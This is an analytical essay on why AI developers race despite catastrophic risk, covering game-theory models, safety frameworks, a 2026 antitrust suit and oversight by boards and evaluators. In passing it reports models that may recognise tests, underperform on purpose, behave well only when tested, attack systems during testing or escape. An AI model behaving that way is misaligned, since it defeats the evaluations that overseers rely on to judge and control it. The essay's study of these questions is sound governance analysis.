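*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) blames the rush to build advanced AI on a coordination problem. Commenting on the essay, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett says he thinks this kind of argument exaggerates the externality. He argues that, unlike a factory whose waste harms only people downstream, an AI company that caused human extinction would kill its own engineers and investors along with everyone else. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and medical breakthroughs, would also be widely shared. Each company's private calculation therefore includes "a big slice of the social calculus". On this view, developers go ahead mainly because they disagree with their critics about the facts.

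Barnett is right that developers have a reason to be careful when they would share in the catastrophe, which is why the developer in the example refuses a 2% risk. Carlsmith similarly points out that everyone involved in creating a doomsday virus would badly want to keep it in the laboratory. But a developer with this reason will still accept risks below its own threshold, and that threshold can be much too high for everyone else.

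An employee might value their own life and those of four relatives at $10 million each. A 1% chance that all five die would then count as a cost of $500,000. If deployment would add $1 million to the value of the employee's shares, it would look worthwhile to them. But a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to 80 million deaths on average. Many real employees would be more careful, because they care about strangers or are rich enough to put a higher price on their own safety.

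Barnett's point about shared benefits is the more important one. The developer in the example counts a thousandth of society's loss but all of society's gain. If society gained $10 trillion, a thousand times as much as the developer, both would stop at a 1% risk and there would be no conflict. If society gained only 50 times as much as the developer, it would stop at 0.05%, which is still 20 times stricter. Whether they conflict therefore depends on whether the developer's share of the benefits is as small as its share of the harm, which nobody has measured for superhuman AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds that even two rivals who each count their own share of global ruin deploy too early, because the total loss is twice what either counts.

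Barnett supports his view with Jones's model in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In that model, a single planner decides for everybody, and everybody shares the growth and the danger equally. This excludes the externality by assumption, so the model can't show that real developers don't face one.

How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on values. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If extra wealth stays fairly valuable as people get richer, a planner should keep using the AI until consumption has grown 55-fold, accepting a total extinction risk of one in three. If extra wealth loses its value faster, the planner should accept a total risk of only about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner should not use the AI in either case.

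Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that a planner with the attitude to risk they consider realistic would accept up to about a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction in exchange for economic growth of 30% a year. The limit rises to 45% for a bolder planner and falls to about 0.001% for a more cautious one. They add that a few political leaders or chief executives will probably make the choice, and that these people's public lives suggest exceptionally little fear of existential risk. Such a person could know the true risk, care about everyone equally and still accept a gamble that most people would refuse.

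People may risk a catastrophe that would kill them too if they think superintelligence could greatly extend their lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by stopping ageing. Launching it at once would then raise their life expectancy if the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to roughly 40 years.

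Bostrom compares launching now with never launching. When he adds the option of waiting for safety to improve, waiting is often better if the initial risk is high, though usually for less than ten years. He counts only people who already exist. Still, an elderly founder who expected to die soon could accept an enormous risk for purely selfish reasons.

### Recklessness, error and self-deception

Developers who go ahead with a dangerous system may understand the risk very differently, so a remedy that works on one may have no effect on another.

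A reckless developer knows the risk and accepts it because other people bear most of it. More information will not help, so someone has to change what the developer stands to lose, for instance through legal liability, or give the decision to people who weigh the harm to everyone. Carlsmith adds that even the threat of death may not deter everybody, since people have knowingly risked their lives for power, glory and scientific discovery.

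Penalties are much less effective against a developer who sincerely believes that the system is safe. A penalty deters in proportion to how likely the developer thinks it is to have to pay, so no penalty is large enough to deter a developer who puts that chance at zero. Better tests and better knowledge of the field are more promising. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey that Hastings-Woodhouse cited, found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried, which fits sincere error better than recklessness.

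Optimists may have all the evidence and still read it too favourably. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators concluded that NASA's "optimistic organizational thinking undermined effective decision-making" (quoted in Bénabou's *Groupthink*). The natural remedy is a second estimate of the risk from people who did not build the system and do not work for its developer.

People who deceive themselves avoid or reinterpret bad news because they would lose something by accepting it. The economist Roland Bénabou (2013) modelled how this spreads through organisations. If your colleagues ignore a warning and their mistake will hurt you, accepting the warning becomes more painful, and you are more tempted to ignore it too. Denial therefore spreads when it harms others, and in a hierarchy it spreads from the leaders down. An AI company that ignored signs of misalignment would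 seem to fit this model well, but the model is theoretical and Bénabou did not test it on AI companies.

More evidence may not help people who have a reason to explain it away. It helps more to remove that reason, or to agree on a stopping rule before anyone knows the results. Carlsmith faced this problem when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledged that holding shares in the company could distort his judgement. In the discussion that followed, he said he would accept them for now and might give them up later. An Anthropic employee replied that shares had almost no effect on their decisions, and that colleagues and a high-status job influenced their thinking more. Another reader answered that people do not notice everything that influences them. Paying safety staff in cash instead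 of shares would not remove the influence of colleagues.

Outsiders can seldom know what a developer believes, but they can observe how it responds to bad news. A developer that is sincerely mistaken about the danger should welcome a better test and act on the result. A reckless one may run the test and deploy despite a bad result. One that is deceiving itself is more likely to find fault with the test, as Silicon Valley Bank did when it disliked its risk model's results and changed the model.

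None of these descriptions fits Carlsmith's own decision well. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. The externality in the example cannot explain why anyone with those beliefs would want a company to continue, because at a 10% risk the developer would expect to lose $100 billion to gain $10 billion. Carlsmith also does not think the medical and economic benefits currently justify building superintelligence. The only viable justification he sees is that somebody else may build it anyway.

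## What does competition between developers do to the decision?

A developer that expects somebody else to build a dangerous system may decide that refusing would only give a rival the lead. If it would hold back knowing that its rivals would too, it needs only enough confidence that they will, but if it would race even then, it needs a penalty or some other new reason to stop.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has names for two situations that competing developers could face. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does best by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In a *stag hunt*, each side does best by matching the other, whether that means racing or holding back. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a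 rabbit alone. A stag hunt is a *coordination problem*, in which each side would hold back if the other did but can't rely on the other to do so.

### How the risk changes the game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, presents a simple model in which two developers each decide whether to build superhuman AI. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If one builds it and keeps control, that developer gains as much as the other loses. If both build it, each has an even chance of being first. Whoever is first may lose control of the system, which is a catastrophe for both.

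Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 10, losing costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 90. Each cell below gives A's average result and then B's. If the first system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gains 5 by racing. If B races, A gets −4.5 by racing and −14 by holding back. Each should therefore race whatever the other does, which leaves both worse off than if neither had built anything.

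At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the same developers are in a stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now A loses 10 if it races while B holds back, so neither developer has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But if A expects B to race, A should still race.

The game changes from one to the other when

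chance of catastrophe = value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of catastrophe)

which is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%, in this example. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% chance would be enough to make it a stag hunt.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that mutual restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well over 50%. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and its ability to retaliate deters others. Ash thinks building a superhuman AI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if a rival secretly builds one. In the essay's model, Ash's 50% figure is right only if the loss from a catastrophe is no greater than the gain from winning.

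The formula leaves out the harm a developer suffers if it loses the race, because a developer that is thinking of breaking an agreement compares racing alone with mutual restraint, and it does not lose to its rival in either case. But that harm does affect how much the developer needs to trust its rival. At the 20% risk, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so. If the harm from losing were 50 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to about 71%. Fear of losing is therefore no reason to break an agreement that both sides are keeping, but it makes such an agreement harder to start.

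The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which that trust is missing. There, Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise call a race between states to build superintelligence a "trust dilemma", not a prisoner's dilemma. Players race in both games, so the race between companies does not show which one they are in. *AI as a Trojan horse race* compares them to chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

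### What the players have to believe

The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. If they also think a catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, they should prefer mutual restraint to racing. One reader objected that they might not see a catastrophe as that much worse if they hope superhuman AI will greatly extend their own lives. If they think winning is as good as a catastrophe is bad, the chance of catastrophe would have to reach 50% before they should prefer restraint. The essay's author agreed that the heads of AI companies might reason like this, but thought most people in government do not.

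Another reader suggested a game in which building the system is certain to kill everyone, so nobody gains by racing, whatever the other side does. The author replied that in the basic model, nobody gains by racing only when the chance of catastrophe is exactly 100%. The same could be true at lower chances if the loser's AI might also cause a catastrophe, because a second developer would then add to the danger.

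*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues the opposite, that the race is a lasting prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most work that requires human thought.) Overfishing also starts as a prisoner's dilemma, but countries gain less by cheating as the fish run out, and they can punish cheats because they deal with each other every year. The gain from a lead in AI does not shrink in this way. The race may also have only one round, and rivals cannot easily see each other's safety problems.

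The same essay acknowledges that a developer gains from winning the race only if it keeps control of what it builds. If racing makes losing control more likely, the payoffs become more like those of a stag hunt. The two essays therefore differ less in their mathematics than in what they assume developers believe. An overconfident developer will race as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the real risk is 20%.

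Both sides also have to see the danger. Suppose developer A puts the risk at 20% and developer B puts it at 5%. B will race whatever A does, and because A knows this, it should race too. Convincing one developer of the danger achieves little if its main rival still thinks the risk is low.

### A race in which teams choose how careful to be

Those payoff tables treat the chance of catastrophe as fixed, but a developer in a close race may also cut safety work to stay ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of this. It works as follows:

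1. Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

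The model predicts a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of seeing a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

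*s* = µ/(*en*)

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
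| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Throughout the table, more teams make disaster more likely, and so does more enmity, except where the risk stays at zero. More surprisingly, information can also raise the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay in front. In the model, extra teams can lower the risk if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

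These results weaken the case for joining the race to make it safer. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the race to one through a minefield in which a single mine endangers everyone. Careful developers have to move fast enough that careless ones cannot overpower them, but slowly enough to avoid setting off a mine. Some also hope to start a "race to the top" by raising the standards that rivals must match. In the model, however, adding a third team can raise the risk from zero to 33% (with µ at 2, enmity at 1 and no information), because all three teams then take fewer precautions. The model assumes that every team is equally willing to cut corners, so a more careful newcomer might add less risk.

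The model also leaves out the decision whether to build the AI at all. Somebody always builds it, and the teams choose only how much care to take. At the highest enmity, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's success. Teams that thought extinction was far worse than losing would have lower enmity and would usually take more care.

### Why agreeing not to build differs from agreeing to be careful

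Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, criticise the 2013 model for leaving out what makes the players invest in the first place. In their own model, published by the research organisation RAND, two countries each choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a chance *x* of being first, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, *c*, for the extra danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

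(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

and in a coordination game much like the stag hunt if the left side is smaller. With invented numbers, suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating alone is then worth an extra 0.2 × 80, or 16, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma unless the shared danger costs each of them more than 16.

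If two countries agree to build slowly, one of them will still come second even if both are careful, so the fear of coming second affects which game they are in. Neither comes second if they agree not to build at all. An agreement to build slowly may therefore be more tempting to break than an agreement not to build, although it requires less of each side.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and each country earns ordinary returns on its AI until then. Suppose that in the round when AGI arrives, accelerating alone is worth 10 more than being careful, after subtracting the danger. If each round has a 10% chance of being that round, both countries can remain careful as long as being careful earns them at least 1.1 more per round before AGI arrives. If the chance is 50%, being careful has to earn them at least 10 more. Restraint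 is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems far off. Companies would probably find the condition hard to meet in any case, since faster developers tend to have better products to sell.

In the RAND model, restraint is easier when developers can check that a rival is keeping its promise, whereas in the 2013 model, knowing how capable a rival is can make a race more dangerous. An agreement might therefore work best if inspectors confirmed that each developer was complying without revealing how close it was to superhuman AI. Abraham and colleagues cite later models of how sanctions, the cost of computing power and changes in what players know can promote cooperation.

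### When the most optimistic developer decides

Having several developers is risky even if they all care only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm than good, the group avoids it only if no member misjudges it, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone. One of their examples is the introduction of European rabbits to Australia, which many people could have done. Thomas Austin released some in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm.

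If each of *N* developers has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one builds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five developers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to build superhuman AI, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will. With ten developers, the chance is 65%. But AI developers use similar methods and tests, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10%, but none of them would notice another's mistake.

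Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests, which they call the principle of conformity. Developers could share their evidence first, or allow for the likelihood that the most optimistic developer has overestimated the benefits. Giving every developer a veto would create the reverse problem. If each of the five had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, at least one would block it 41% of the time.

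*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online reply, points out that the result depends on everyone acting only on their own impression. A careful thinker would notice that their decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead, in which case the others have probably seen bad signs. That is a reason to hold back. But if everybody held back for this reason, their inaction would reveal nothing about what they had seen. The solution is for each of them to act on a good impression only some of the time.

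The reply gives the example of 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time and who each act on a favourable impression about 15% of the time. If the project is harmful, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 43%, compared with 99% if everyone with a favourable impression acts on it. A majority vote has about a 2% chance of error.

Some evidence suggests that people can reason in this way. The reply cites a study of US federal auctions in which firms allowed for the risk that the winning bidder has overestimated what the prize is worth. But a rival's refusal to build also leaves the market open, so a commercial developer might see it as an opportunity, even though it could be a warning about the system.

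### What players did in 43 simulated races

Much of this theory assumes that players calculate well. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe what people did in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game. Three of them ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Two teams played governments, normally those of the United States and China, and two played technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and research projects without knowing the others' choices, and could keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, often by rolling dice. If a team deployed the most advanced AI in the game, another roll helped decide whether it was safe.

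No team delayed deploying that AI because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. The companies spent a lot of time telling governments that safety was important, but often neglected it themselves until the end. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it was complying, and usually at least one was not. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it finishing.

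Some groups of players paused development before they reached the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this often prevented a catastrophe, though they suspect such a pause is less realistic. If real developers behave similarly, it will be easier to get them to stop before they have a finished system than afterwards. The best results came when players started building trust early and made agreements with strong verification.

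The games have serious limits as evidence about real decisions. The facilitators designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the study. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They created the game mainly for teaching, and made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality. Teams could win by reaching advanced AI, so the rules encouraged racing. The players were mostly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, and many worked on AI or were training to. They did not risk their lives or companies by deploying, and had only a few hours to build trust.

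The lack of delays is still striking, because many of these players knew about AI risk and some may have cared more about safety than a typical executive does. It shows that knowing about the danger does not reliably stop people from racing when the rules reward it. But it is weak evidence of how often real companies would race. Anthropic, for example, has paused the release of new advanced models.

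### May competitors agree to slow down?

If developers need to trust one another before they hold back, talking and making promises could help, but it can also get them into legal trouble. US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, for example by limiting what they produce. A company that slows down on its own makes no such agreement, but it also has no assurance that its rivals will slow down too.

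Four customers of AI companies sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would give subscribers less for their money. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the four pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the country. According to the lawsuit, most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day calling for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each replied that they agreed.

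A court would have to decide whether those statements amounted to an agreement or whether four executives had only expressed similar opinions. The customers say they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies decided by private agreement how safe it was. The lawsuit is therefore partly about who should control the pace of AI development, as well as whether anyone should slow it.

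Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. In his essay, he asked the US government to mediate between the companies or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI could start work without waiting for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. Each company can improve its own tests and publish the results without consulting its rivals. But a promise to hold back a model only if the others do the same looks much more like the kind of agreement that the lawsuit challenges.

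A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Fortune reports that President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation.

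## Do AI companies hold back dangerous models on their own?

Unless a government sets limits for every developer, a company that wants to hold back has to bind itself. The leading developers have tried to do this with safety frameworks, which are supposed to work in four steps:

1. The company names a *capability threshold*, such as the ability to help an amateur build a biological weapon.
2. It states which safeguards a model needs once it crosses that threshold.
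3. It names the people who decide whether the safeguards are good enough.
4. If they are not, the company halts training or release until they are.

Only the last step makes the framework a gate. A company can complete the other three and still go ahead with a dangerous model.

### A model that crossed a threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did, making Astra the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

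The April 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level for hacking until it had specified adequate safeguards. In mid-August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described more secure research environments, wider monitoring of models' written reasoning and more alignment research. The monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI later released Astra.

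The threshold did some good, since it led OpenAI to pay for expensive safeguards. But OpenAI had also set the threshold, run the tests and decided which safeguards were adequate, so the case shows little about what it would do if stopping were the only safe option. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. It had good reason to after the attack on Hugging Face, but a company that can change its own rules as a model approaches the limit is not bound the way a licence holder is.

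In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that standard "aspirational" because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. It was still working on a framework to turn the idea into rules.

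### How the three frameworks compare

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google added lower levels, which it tracks as a model approaches some of the critical ones. Such early warnings would give a company time to prepare safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both sets of levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also discusses whether the model noticed it was being tested or did badly on purpose.

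Anthropic's policy has moved away from fixed triggers and towards written argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is built around risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger is acceptable. In the August report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. It had also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the previous report.

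The table compares the main features. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the last three rows describe versions from 2025, which both companies have since revised or begun to revise.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What calls for safeguards | Thresholds, and the findings of risk reports | "High" and "Critical" capability levels | Critical capability levels, with lower levels as a warning |
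| Who decides | Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Executives, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them | Internal governance bodies |
| What happens if safeguards are missing | No promise to pause alone, since February 2026 | At the Critical level for hacking, development halts until the company specifies adequate safeguards | No general release until the company accepts a safety case |
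| What happens if rivals move ahead | The company may count only the risk it adds, if the board and trust approve | The company may lower its requirements | The company may not apply the framework unless others do something similar |

All three companies left themselves a way to relax their commitments if a rival was less careful. OpenAI's 2025 clause applied if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2025 policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

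Such a clause is reasonable for one company, because withholding a dangerous model protects few people if criminals can already get a similar one elsewhere. It makes less sense for a misaligned model that might escape, because each additional system is another chance for something to go wrong. If every framework has such a clause, a single careless release can loosen all of them.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

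Anthropic's framework used to contain the clearest promise to stop. According to GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

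On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier safety policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped the promise to pause even if nobody else did. Semafor reported that a board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy, quoted in PC Gamer, argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, its least careful rivals would set the pace of the field, and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research.

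Anthropic (2026) wrote that it wanted the change to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy added a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. *Time* reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

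If careful developers stop and a reckless one does not, the risk can rise. This is a serious reason not to stop alone for long, but a developer could still have promised to stop if its main rivals stopped too. Such a promise would have given those rivals something to rely on, although antitrust law might have made it difficult.

Anthropic also no longer has the kind of stopping rule that Kroll and colleagues recommend, a fixed limit that employees could cite. Under the new policy, employees have to persuade the leadership that the risks outweigh the downsides of falling behind, and those downsides will probably seem greatest when the race is closest.

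### The record so far

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No frontier company did so. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much from such weak models. That is a reason to doubt the pause's usefulness, but it doesn't explain why every company refused. Each company could also point out that the others had not stopped.

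Companies have more often held back a release. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Claude reached the public in March 2023, four months after OpenAI's ChatGPT, so without the delay, Anthropic would probably have released first. In 2026, Anthropic also limited access to its Mythos Preview model. On 30 September, Google released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a restricted group for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

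These decisions show that companies will sometimes give up revenue for safety. They are weaker evidence of how companies would handle a misaligned system, since a model withheld from the public may still be running inside the company.

Anthropic went further in November 2026. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described delays at three different stages:

| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | How long |
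|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its *misuse classifiers*, programs that detect harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Limited use while this work continued |
| Pretraining of the next model | Better security for the weights, and better alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

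News reports disagreed about what Anthropic was delaying by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that it was the release of a finished model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that it was pretraining. Amodei's essay supports the second reading. He applies the six weeks to pretraining in the passage that Rojas (2026) quotes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The passage about releases, which Johnson quotes, gives a condition but no date.

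Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the pretraining delay and Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to safety projects. This reassignment could matter more than the later start date. Lifland estimated that a six-week pause in one pretraining run would gain only a few days, but assumed that the rest of the research would continue as before.

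Anthropic made a real sacrifice if its rivals used the six weeks to catch up. Lotz reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. The rise is some evidence that caution does not always lower a company's share price, though share prices move for many reasons, especially less than two weeks after a company goes public.

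Anthropic announced more delays than one might have expected in the nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause. This does not show that the pledge was unnecessary, because its models had become much more capable and several had attacked real systems during tests. A company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much of a delay is due to restraint, because training can start late for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips.

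Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar criticism of earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step, but that the whole frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". He also thought companies had still not put serious preventative controls in place. Anthropic may soon make its pace more predictable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a policy framework on the speed of AI research, separate from its safeguards for particular models.

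### What a board can stop

A board of directors can stop any project in its company if it hears about the danger in time and is willing to act. It can refuse approval, change the safety framework or dismiss the chief executive. But directors meet only occasionally and get most of their information from the executives they oversee.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. This was the greatest power the board had, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The episode showed that a board's formal authority gives it little control if the staff will follow the chief executive elsewhere, although the dispute was not about whether to release a particular model.

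Anthropic's structure offers somewhat more protection. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its public mission against profit, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve certain risky decisions. The trust also wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its progress towards goals such as solving the technical problems of AI safety. An annual commentary could embarrass the company after a bad decision but would come too late to prevent it.

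### What embedded evaluators can stop

*Embedded evaluators* are outside specialists who work within an AI company and have much the same access as its employees. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, whether or not its rivals did the same. Amodei says their job is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

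Johnson reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had brought in people from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI had begun a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and what the assessors may publish.

A company usually judges its own compliance with its safety framework. Embedded evaluators could fix this serious weakness, because they can see a model before release and notice if the staff quietly weaken a test. They have already produced information that a company might have preferred to keep private. For example, METR relied on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving.

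However, these evaluators cannot stop a company from training or deploying a model. Bank supervisors have the legal power to penalise a bank that ignores them, whereas an AI company that ignores voluntary evaluators faces bad publicity at most and can end the arrangement. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which helps it compare them, but it depends on both companies for much of the access it needs. Evaluators would also have trouble recognising a dangerous model if it behaved well whenever it detected a test.

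### What employees can stop

Employees often see a problem first. On 24 November, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problems could be fixed, but others doubted it.

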